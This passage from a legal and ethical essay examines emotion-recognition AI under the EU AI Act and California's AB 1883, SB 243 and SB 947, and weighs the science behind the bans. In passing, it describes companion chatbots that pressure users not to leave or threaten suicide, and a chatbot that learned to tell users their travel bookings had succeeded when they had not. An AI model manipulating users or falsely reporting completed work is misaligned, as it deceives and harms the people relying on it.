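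Some chatbot failures have little to do with detecting emotions. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which a small percentage of companion users disclosed a mental health crisis, and the chatbots often gave inadequate or potentially harmful replies. Those users had already said what was wrong, so a better emotion detector would have added little.

Other protections don't require a diagnosis. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which concerns teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends letting conversations end naturally and says the chatbot should never express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves. A developer can apply that rule to every user and test it by saying goodbye to the chatbot. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companions, includes conversations in which the user wants to leave. In one published example, Gemini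 3.1 Flash Lite lets the user go without pressuring them to stay.

Developers who use a distress detector also create a record of who is vulnerable and when, the kind of information the leaked Facebook document described. They can reduce the risk of misuse by using the detector's readings only to choose the next reply, keeping them away from advertisers and deleting them when the conversation ends.

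## What the laws forbid and allow

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions," except for medical or safety reasons. An employer in the EU who ran emotion recognition software on a job applicant's interview would almost certainly be breaking the law. A shop could run the same software on its customers if it informed them and complied with data protection law.

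Recital 44 of the Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban. The first is the "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of the technology. Barrett and colleagues applied these three standards, among others, to research on faces. The second is the imbalance of power at work and in education. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a one-page summary of the ban from Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, states more bluntly that AI cannot reliably infer people's emotions from data.

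Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are non-binding, so a court could disagree with any of the examples below. "Allowed" means only that Article 5(1)(f) doesn't ban the practice, though other laws might.

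| Practice | Commission's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting how often a newsreader smiles | Allowed | A smile is a movement, not an emotion |
| Inferring from a frown that an employee is angry with customers | Banned | Anger is an emotion |
| Detecting that a pilot is tired | Allowed | Fatigue is a physical state |
| Judging the tone of a written article | Allowed | Text is not biometric data |
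| Inferring emotions from the way someone types at work | Banned | Typing patterns are biometric data |
| Reading job applicants' emotions | Banned | Recruitment counts as the workplace |
| Tracking the anger of call-centre staff | Banned | They are at work |
| Tracking the anger of their customers | Allowed | Customers are not workers |
| Using emotion recognition in a language app at home | Allowed | No school is involved |
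| Using the same app because a school requires it | Banned | The school is responsible for its use |
| Monitoring staff for burnout | Banned | The medical exception doesn't cover wellbeing |

### Smiles, boredom and fatigue

The ban applies to companies that sell the software as well as to the employers and schools that use it. How it applies to sellers is less clear when a product has several uses. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that a product can fall under the ban because it can infer emotions, but this capability can't be enough on its own, since a company may legally sell much the same software to advertisers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, it is unclear whether the ban covers a program that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer the speakers' emotions.

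The Act allows software to detect a smile, a frown or a raised voice at work, but not to conclude that the worker is happy or angry. Calling the result an attitude rather than an emotion doesn't avoid the ban, because the Commission counts an "angry attitude" as an emotion too.

This still leaves employers considerable freedom. A supermarket can't use software to infer whether its cashiers are happy, but it could apparently count their smiles and reward those who smile most. The cashiers might not notice much difference between the two practices. The supermarket's legal position would be weaker if managers treated the counts as a measure of how staff feel, because the exemption for visible expressions doesn't cover using them to infer emotions.

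The Commission interprets "emotion" broadly to include boredom, anxiety, and students' interest and attention, but the ban does not cover fatigue or pain. An employer could therefore use software to detect that a clerk is tired but not that he is bored, although drooping eyelids might indicate either. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out that tiredness and pain produce expressions that software can mistake for emotions, and that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle whether moods count as emotions.

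### Why the ban doesn't reach text

Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission limits the ban to systems that use them. It takes this limit from the Act's general definition of an emotion recognition system, so that the ban covers the same kinds of software as the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. They include facial expressions, voice, gait, heartbeat and EEG recordings.

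An employer may not infer that a worker is angry from how she types an email, but this provision doesn't forbid inferring it from what she wrote. That is odd, because her words are probably much better evidence. The Commission's example of permitted text analysis is mild and concerns the style of an article, and the Commission doesn't discuss transcripts of speech. An employer who turned an interview recording into text and gave only the text to a language model could argue that the ban doesn't apply.

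A court could also narrow the definition of biometric data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, counts data as biometric only if they allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. The Commission thinks the AI Act's wider definition applies here. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that, under Recital 14 of the Act, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. On that reading, the ban might not cover software that interprets a person's expressions but can't identify the person.

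### Who counts as a worker or student

The Commission treats almost any place where people work as a workplace, including shops, stadiums, cars and video calls. Contractors, trainees and volunteers have the same protection as employees. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes the ban as applying from recruitment to dismissal. In education, the ban covers public and private institutions, students of any age, and applicants taking admission tests.

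Call centres are a harder case, because every call has at least two speakers. Software may track the customer's anger, for example to help staff cope with it, but it may not track the employee's. A supermarket or bank may use cameras to look for customers who seem about to commit a robbery, as long as it has sufficient safeguards and makes sure it isn't tracking employees. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this guidance superficial, since one system might pick up customers and employees at once.

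The Commission also allows call-centre workers to use emotion recognition for personal training, as long as human resources staff never see the results and the results don't affect the worker's job. Trainee actors and teachers may use it in role-play on similar terms. Article 5(1)(f) contains no exception for training, so these permissions rest on the Commission's interpretation. Workers would also find it hard to check whether their managers had seen the results.

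Whether a use is banned can depend on a single feature of the software. A university is allowed to use software that tracks students' eyes during an online exam to see whether they are looking at forbidden notes, but the ban applies if the software also detects anxiety.

### The medical and safety exceptions

The Commission leaves employers little room to justify emotion recognition as a health measure. Therapeutic uses must involve medical devices with the CE mark, which indicates conformity with EU requirements. Software that helps an employee with autism or makes work more accessible to someone who is blind or deaf could qualify, but general monitoring of stress, motivation or job satisfaction doesn't. Software meant to detect depression at work doesn't qualify either, even if the employer wants to help.

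"Safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer could monitor a worker's stress or lapses in concentration if they posed a specific danger, such as while operating a dangerous machine or handling hazardous chemicals. The employer couldn't then use the readings to assess the worker's performance.

Even when an exception applies, the Commission expects employers to show an objective need, limit how long they use the software and on whom, and consider whether something less intrusive would work. As one safeguard, it suggests getting a written expert opinion on the specific use. Employers must also consult workers or their representatives where employment law requires it.

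### Are intentions covered?

The Act defines emotion recognition systems to include those that infer intentions, but Article 5(1)(f), which contains the ban, and Recital 44 mention only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban seems to leave intentions out. It gives the example of software that infers from an employee's face in video meetings that she intends to resign. The Commission states in its guidelines that the ban covers both emotions and intentions, and the Dutch data protection authority reads it the same way.

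The Act doesn't define "intention," and the Commission's examples don't settle whether the ban covers intentions. In one, software infers from a student's voice or gestures that he is furious and about to become violent, which combines an emotion with a prediction. In another, a bank uses software to detect people who intend to commit a robbery. The Commission allows this because the people are customers, but insists that the bank not track employees. That condition would be unnecessary if the ban didn't cover intentions.

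The Forum's reading fits the wording better. A court might also hesitate to stretch a ban that carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The best argument for the Commission's reading is that if the ban didn't cover intentions, a vendor could replace the label "angry" with "likely to resign" and sell the same software to employers.

The ban is similarly hard to apply to products that don't label emotions. Suen and colleagues' software, for example, predicted how much deception applicants would admit to, which isn't clearly an emotion or an intention. Even if the ban didn't cover such software, the Act's rules for high-risk systems would eventually apply, because they cover systems that employers use to evaluate applicants.

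### Emotion recognition in shops and apps

In a joint opinion on the draft AI Act, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversee EU data protection, called inferring emotions with AI "highly undesirable" and recommended prohibiting it, except for certain health or research purposes. Lawmakers adopted a much narrower ban that covers only work and education. Elsewhere, they classified emotion recognition from biometric data as high-risk, so it is legal but comes with extra duties.

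Those duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The ban on emotion inference at work and in education stayed in force.

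Once the duties apply, providers will have to manage risks, document their systems, make human oversight possible and declare how accurate the systems are. The effect of the accuracy duty will depend heavily on whether regulators accept accuracy measured against annotators' labels or ask for accuracy measured against what people felt. Many existing products may not have to comply at first, because the Act gives systems already on the market a grace period that lasts until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarified the scope of this grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

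The Omnibus did not delay the duty to inform people, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Under Article 50, anyone who uses an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it that it is operating, with an exception for some lawful uses in criminal investigations. A shop that analyses customers' faces for emotion must therefore inform them, and a customer who sees the notice can avoid the shop. But Article 50 doesn't require the shop to tell her that the software labelled her "angry," so she may not know there is a label to correct.

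Enforcement of these duties has started unevenly. On 6 August 2026, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor for them.

Because these rules also depend on biometric data, a companion app that infers loneliness from a user's typed messages isn't an emotion recognition system under the Act. It must still make clear that the user is talking to an AI. If the app infers loneliness from her tone of voice, it becomes a high-risk system and must tell her about the inference. A developer might avoid both consequences by transcribing her speech and analysing only the words.

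Other EU rules close part of this gap for some workers. Directive 2024/2831 covers people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. It prohibits platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data about workers' emotional or psychological state. The ban isn't limited to biometric data, so it would also cover a platform that analysed its riders' chat messages for signs of anger. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The AI Act also lets them keep or adopt rules that protect workers better than it does.

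### The separate ban on manipulation

A company can manipulate people without inferring their emotions, and the Act deals with that in a different provision. Article 5(1)(a) applies everywhere, not just at work or in education, and doesn't depend on biometric data. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker* breaks it into six conditions, all of which a case must meet:

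1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
4. The techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
5. People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
6. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

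The last condition excludes a lot of everyday manipulation. A companion chatbot that answers a goodbye by saying it has one more thing to tell the user may exploit her curiosity, but it would be hard to show that staying another minute or so seriously harmed her. There would be a stronger case against a companion that threatened suicide when its user tried to end the relationship.

Small harms might still count if they affect enough people. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen explains in its summary of the manipulation ban that harm can be serious because of its effect on one person or because it affects many. A regulator could try to apply this to an app that delays millions of users from leaving every evening, but would have to prove the other conditions, including that those users would otherwise have left.

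The chatbot that learned to tell people their travel bookings had gone through gave deceptive answers, and a user who arrived at the airport without a ticket could suffer a real loss. But nobody had designed it to deceive. Under the third condition, an effect on behaviour is enough, so the developer wouldn't need to have intended to distort anyone's decisions. It is harder to say whether a technique learned by trial and error is "purposefully" deceptive.

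Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit, in harmful ways, vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation, according to another summary from Digitaliseringsstyrelsen. Targeting teenagers when they feel worthless, as the leaked Facebook document described, could fall under this ban because of their age. An adult who merely feels lonely isn't in any of these groups, although her loneliness may be connected with a disability or her social situation. If it isn't, she has to rely on the general ban on manipulation.

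### A Hungarian bank and Danish telemarketers

Data protection law restricted emotion recognition even before the AI Act. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority ruled that Budapest Bank had broken several of the GDPR's main principles by using AI to recognise the emotions of employees and customers from their voices. It fined the bank and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority also required a separate balancing of interests for employees, because their subordinate position made them vulnerable.

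The authority treated the voice recordings as ordinary personal data, not as biometric data, which would have brought in stricter rules under the GDPR. The case is therefore a warning to companies that plan to rely on gaps in the AI Act's ban. Under the Commission's guidelines, Article 5(1)(f) does not prohibit a call centre from tracking its customers' anger, but a data protection authority may still object. It could also object to an employer who infers workers' emotions from their emails, since emails can contain personal data too.

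In September 2026 Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced that it had completed its first inspections of AI practices prohibited under the AI Act, with telemarketing among the industries inspected (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The announcement is not evidence that Denmark has enforced the ban on emotion inference in particular, because the agency also enforces the bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities, social scoring and building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping (*Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*). A telemarketer could break several of these bans, for example by deceiving customers or by analysing the voices of its own staff to infer their emotions.

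### California's ban at work

California's ban is shorter than the EU's and in some ways broader. AB 1883, which became law on 30 September 2026, prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state." The bill began as a general workplace surveillance law, and earlier versions also restricted facial and gait recognition and inferences about workers' religion or disability, but legislators removed these parts. The statute sets no start date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027 under California's default rule.

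Unlike the EU ban, AB 1883 seems to cover emotions inferred from text. It defines a surveillance tool as anything that collects employees' data, activities, communications, actions, biometrics or behaviour by means other than direct observation by a person. An AI system that reads employees' emails or chat messages and estimates their mood fits that definition. The statute doesn't mention text, but nothing in it limits the ban to biometric data.

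The job applicant, however, would probably be better off in Europe. AB 1883 protects employees, defined as people employed by an employer, so someone who is only being interviewed doesn't appear to qualify. The law would therefore not prevent a company from rejecting her because software classified her as angry, though it would prevent the company from using the software on her after hiring her.

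Call centres may again be hard to classify. The rule covers only tools used on employees, but the emotional state can be "an individual's," which might include a customer's. If software records an employee's calls and labels only the customers as angry, a lawyer could argue that the rule applies or that it doesn't. A camera that watches only shoppers is easier to defend because it isn't used on employees.

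AB 1883 separately bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect neural data, meaning data from measuring activity in an employee's central or peripheral nervous system. An employer couldn't require staff to wear an AI-equipped EEG headset even if the software never inferred an emotion. The ban less clearly covers a wristband that measures sweating, which the nervous system controls but which isn't itself nervous activity.

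The statute allows employers to use surveillance tools "to ensure safety" but doesn't define the phrase, so an employer has more room to argue that stress monitoring qualifies than it would in the EU. The statute has no medical exception, but it does exempt some aircraft, national security, military, space and defence work, only where a tool is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract.

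An employer who breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 per violation. If each of 1,000 monitored workers counted as one violation, the maximum would be $500,000, but the statute has no rule for counting violations. California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law and can ask a court for an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees. Earlier drafts would also have let employees sue on their own, but legislators removed that provision. A penalty can still go to the employee.

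### Laws that require companies to notice distress

While these laws stop employers from inferring emotions, others require chatbot companies to respond to users' emotions. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made. They must use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. People injured by a violation can sue for damages.

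SB 243 ties the referral to what a user expresses, so a chatbot doesn't have to infer hidden despair from typing speed or tone of voice. This is much easier than recognizing emotions in general, although the chatbot still has to distinguish a real statement of intent from a song lyric or a joke.

In December 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration published more demanding draft rules on human-like AI services for comment. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. They would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user explicitly said she was going to kill or harm herself, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact her guardian or emergency contact.

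The draft reserved its most intrusive response for explicit statements, which are better evidence than a change in tone. For the two-hour reminder, a provider only has to track time. But assessing users' emotions and dependence would require it to monitor all of them, including the great majority who are in no danger. Time spent is also a poor measure of dependence on its own, because someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours may be lonely, practising a language or writing a novel.

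## Does the science justify the bans?

The research on faces is a good reason to distrust software that labels a particular job applicant angry. It is a weaker reason for a ban that covers offices but not shops, because the software is no more reliable on customers than on workers.

In Recital 44, EU lawmakers don't rely only on the weak science and the imbalance of power. They also infer from the weak science that the systems may discriminate and intrude on people's rights. The inference about intrusion is doubtful, since software that read feelings perfectly would presumably intrude more than software that guessed. The case for a ban is easier to assess as four separate claims:

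1. The systems don't work.
2. They make more mistakes about some groups than about others.
3. They intrude on people even when they are right.
4. Workers and students can't refuse them.

Better software would undermine the first claim and part of the second. It might make the third more serious, and it would not affect the fourth.

### What better software would change

Alexandra Prégent, a philosopher at Leiden University, calls the AI Act's scientific justification "normatively fragile" in her doctoral thesis, *Emotional privacy* (2026). She reads the Act as protecting people from inaccurate or biased emotion recognition rather than from emotion recognition itself, so the protection may weaken as the technology improves. The Future of Privacy Forum, interpreting the same recital, considers the imbalance of power the main reason for the ban.

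The ban applies regardless of accuracy, so even a company that proved its software flawless couldn't sell it to employers for reading their staff's emotions unless lawmakers changed the Act. Prégent's worry is therefore mostly about politics, since a vendor with good test results could cite the recital when lobbying for a change.

Such results are at least conceivable. In a separate chapter, *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies* (2026), Prégent argues that one can accept Barrett's critique and still think that accurate systems are possible. Barrett criticizes the idea that each emotion has a fixed signature, but a system that combined many signals and adapted to each person would need only enough regularity to sort feelings into rough categories. Prégent grants that no current system can do this, and software that analyzes only faces probably never will, because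 people often don't show what they feel. But legislators who want a ban to last shouldn't base it on a prediction that engineers will fail to build accurate systems.

The second claim depends only partly on accuracy. Perfectly accurate software wouldn't make more mistakes about one group than another, but employers and officials could still use it to discriminate. Prégent's thesis describes SPOT, a $900 million American programme that screened air travellers for signs of stress, fear or deception. The signs of stress may have been real, but they didn't reliably indicate a threat, and the programme singled out groups who have more reason to be nervous around the authorities. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another are anxious at a checkpoint. Software that detected anxiety perfectly would flag people from the first group at three times the rate of the second, even if nobody in either group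 was dangerous.

### When the reading is right

In the earlier example, people were angry in 50 of 1,000 moments, and the software reported anger correctly 15 times and wrongly 95 times. Perfect software would accuse nobody falsely, but it would reveal all 50 angry moments. If *w* is the harm of a wrong label and *d* is the harm of exposing real anger, the totals are

$$95w + 15d \quad \text{(the software in the example)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 50d \quad \text{(perfect software)}$$

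The perfect software does more harm if exposing real anger (*d*) is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as a wrong label (*w*). Many people would doubt that it is, since someone can lose a job over a false accusation as easily as over a true one. But more employers would buy software that worked. If ten times as many did, its total harm would be 500*d*, and it would do more harm if *d* were more than about a fifth of *w*.

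Exposing a real feeling can be harmful partly because it invades privacy. Oakland Privacy, a group that supported California's ban, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that people's silent thoughts and daily feelings are "literally what privacy is made of."

Prégent adds a social reason. People use expressions to influence others as well as to report feelings. A teacher hides her frustration so as not to discourage a struggling student, and someone who is still irritated apologises to a friend because he knows he was wrong. If a screen showed "frustration" or "irritation" in real time, the student and the friend might respond to the label rather than to the teacher's calm manner or the apology.

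This argument is less convincing for friends than for institutions. A friend can see that an apology is reluctant and value it more for the effort. Prégent replies that some goods depend on people being able to commit themselves to forgiveness or patience before they feel it, and that no new custom could fully replace this. That may be too strong, because people already keep promises that others know they resent. Prégent also gives the example of a nurse whose managers evaluate her on her anxiety instead of on how well she reassures patients. This is harder to answer, because the nurse can't ask her managers to ignore the reading as she could ask a friend.

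Software can also intrude without being accurate. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research group, argues in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024) that harms to privacy and autonomy exist "regardless of the efficacy of the product." EPIC's claim that the systems don't work slightly weakens this argument, because software that learns nothing about people's feelings can't expose them. But it still records their faces and voices, and people who think it works may hide what they feel. EPIC cites a survey, covering school surveillance in general, in which 58% of students said they held back their honest thoughts because of monitoring. Emine Akar, a researcher quoted in HR Brew's *California lawmakers look to curb use of ‘emotional AI’ at work*, similarly warns that machines "may begin to discipline us."

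### Who can refuse

Asking people for consent may not be enough to justify using the technology. EPIC points out that consent under EU data protection law must be freely given, and students can hardly give it freely when a school films everyone in the class. Letting people opt out may not help much either. Calm job applicants have the least to lose by agreeing to the software, so an employer may become suspicious of anyone who declines, until everyone feels obliged to agree.

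However, people's inability to refuse a practice isn't enough to justify banning it. Students can't refuse exams, and few applicants can refuse to provide references. Unequal power makes a harmful practice worse, so the fourth claim justifies a ban only when combined with at least one of the others.

If power matters this much, it is strange that the EU's ban leaves out borders and police stations. A traveller is even less free to walk away than an applicant. Marda and Jakubowska, of the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, criticised iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded experiment that tried to tell from travellers' faces whether they were lying. The legal scholar Georgios Bouchagiar, whose paper PYMNTS summarises, is particularly worried about police inferring emotions that no human observer could see. He argues that the Act protects people less than the European Parliament originally envisioned.

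Even a system with high accuracy can produce mostly false alarms at a border if few travellers are imposters. AVATAR, an American system that questions travellers and monitors their eyes, voice and posture, caught 85% of imposters in a 2013 trial in Bucharest and wrongly flagged 15% of innocent people, according to Prégent's thesis. At those rates, if one traveller in 100 were an imposter, about 95% of the people it flagged would be innocent.

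Many critics therefore want a wider ban. EPIC would ban emotion recognition everywhere. Amnesty International (2025) asked the Dutch authorities to prohibit it wherever human rights are at stake, warning that repressive governments use it against marginalised communities. The Dutch data protection authority has been more cautious, calling emotion recognition in customer service, smartwatches and language models "dubious and risky" and asking for strict regulation (MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is ‘risky,’ Dutch privacy regulator warns*, 2025). Its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said that anyone who wants to recognise emotions must do so very carefully and with reliable technology, which is often lacking (Security Management's *AP waarschuwt voor inzetten AI bij herkennen van emoties*). More reliable technology would address part of Wolfsen's objection, but not Amnesty's concern that governments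 use it for repression.

### Customers, emails and emergencies

The EU bans AI that infers emotions from workers' faces, but not from their emails or from shoppers' faces. A ban based only on the technology's unreliability would also cover shops, and one based only on employers' power over workers would also cover emails. The EU's ban therefore applies roughly where both arguments are strong.

That is a reasonable political compromise, but it has awkward results. The law treats a shopper and someone phoning her own bank about a frozen account alike as customers, although only the shopper can usually go elsewhere. Leaving out text is harder to defend. If a language model can infer more from a worker's messages than a camera system can from her face, the privacy argument for a ban is stronger for messages. California's lawmakers avoided this problem by not limiting their ban to biometric data.

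The medical and safety exceptions make more sense as a judgement about the harm a mistake would do than as one about accuracy, because a system doesn't become more accurate when its purpose is good. A false alarm that tells a crane operator to take a break wastes a few minutes, but the same false alarm in his personnel file could keep him from being promoted. So it can be reasonable to allow the safety use and forbid the personnel use, as long as the safety readings stay out of the personnel file.

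EPIC rejects even these exceptions because it thinks other methods would serve the same purposes. For example, governments can keep drowsy drivers off the road by limiting driving hours, and vehicles can detect swerving. This argument works for drivers, whose fatigue the Act doesn't count as an emotion anyway, but it doesn't cover every emergency. A voice-based aggression detector reportedly alerted security staff at a Florida hospital before anyone could press a panic button. Such detectors are not very dependable, however. ProPublica tested one trained in a Dutch pub district and found that cheering, loud laughter and coughing could set it off.

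Accessibility is a more difficult case. Leiden University reports that Prégent, despite her objections, sees possible benefits, including helping some people recognise emotions and detecting neurological disorders early. But a tool that helps an autistic employee recognise how his colleagues feel has to analyse those colleagues, who may not have agreed to it. If it wrongly labels one of them as angry, it could also damage his relationship with that colleague.

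The laws that require chatbot companies to notice distress are easier to reconcile with the bans, because a user who writes that she wants to die has disclosed her feelings herself. The two kinds of law could still conflict if a Californian employer offered its staff a companion chatbot. One law might require a response to suicidal messages while AB 1883 forbade inferring emotions from them, though AB 1883's undefined exception for safety probably resolves this.

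### What the opponents get right

Opponents of California's AB 1883 mainly complained that it was too broad. Local governments feared that it would prohibit security cameras, key fobs and messaging platforms such as Slack. Early drafts gave some basis for these fears, since they also restricted tools that identify workers engaged in legally protected activities. After lawmakers narrowed the bill, the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) still described it as severely restraining productivity monitoring, but the final text does not restrict ordinary productivity monitoring.

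A narrower version of the complaint is still valid. If a manager asks a language model to summarise a week of team messages and the summary mentions that someone seemed frustrated, the employer may have broken the law, even though nobody bought the tool to read emotions. AB 1883 also has no exception for research, so an employer apparently couldn't run emotion recognition on its own staff even to find out whether it works.

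Business groups suggested rules about when an employer may use such tools to take action against a worker, instead of what they called a blanket prohibition. California now also has a rule of this kind, SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on the same day as AB 1883. It bars employers from disciplining or firing workers solely on the basis of an automated system, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* explains that the employer must also notify the worker and that the law takes effect in July 2027.

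Corroboration is useful only if it adds evidence. If a system labels someone "angry" and a manager treats the scowl in the same video as confirmation, the manager is counting one piece of weak evidence twice.

### A ban, a test or a limit on decisions

Lawmakers could also require companies to prove, before selling an emotion recognition system, that it measures what its intended subjects feel in the intended setting. The table compares this approach with the other two, assuming that companies obey the rules.

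| Problem | Ban on inferring emotions | Duty to prove validity | Limit on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer acts on a wrong label | Prevents it | Makes it rarer | Prevents some cases |
| Mistakes fall mainly on one group | Prevents it | Reduces it if each group must be tested | Does little |
| An employer learns that a worker really is angry | Prevents it | Allows it | Allows it, but restricts the response |
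| Workers feel they must look cheerful | Helps, unless employers may still count smiles | May make it worse | Does little |
| People lose a useful tool | Causes it, apart from the exceptions | Causes it only if the tool fails | Avoids it |

A duty to prove validity fits the scientific evidence best. It would remove most products that label individuals' emotions, in shops as well as offices, but still allow one that worked. Regulators would have to decide what counts as proof. Prégent's thesis cites Cabitza, Campagner and Mattioli, who argue that accuracy is meaningless for face-reading software because there is no reliable truth to compare its output with. If regulators agreed, no product could pass, and the duty would amount to a ban. If they accepted agreement with annotators as proof, many poor products would pass. Agreement with people's repeated self-reports would be a better test.

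Even a valid emotion-recognition product would let employers and teachers monitor feelings that people have good reason to keep private. The case for a ban is therefore strongest at work and in schools, and it doesn't depend on Barrett being right about emotions. Customers can more often refuse, so for them it might be enough to strictly require companies to prove that their products are valid.

A ban on inferring emotions won't free workers from having to display them, though. The Japanese supermarket chain Aeon introduced a system called Mr Smile that rates the "length and sincerity" of employees' smiles. Under the EU's rules, Aeon would probably have to drop only the sincerity score.

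Neither AB 1883 nor SB 947 covers job applicants. SB 947 applies to discipline and dismissal but not hiring. HR Brew notes that an earlier bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems in hiring decisions as well, but Newsom vetoed it in 2025.
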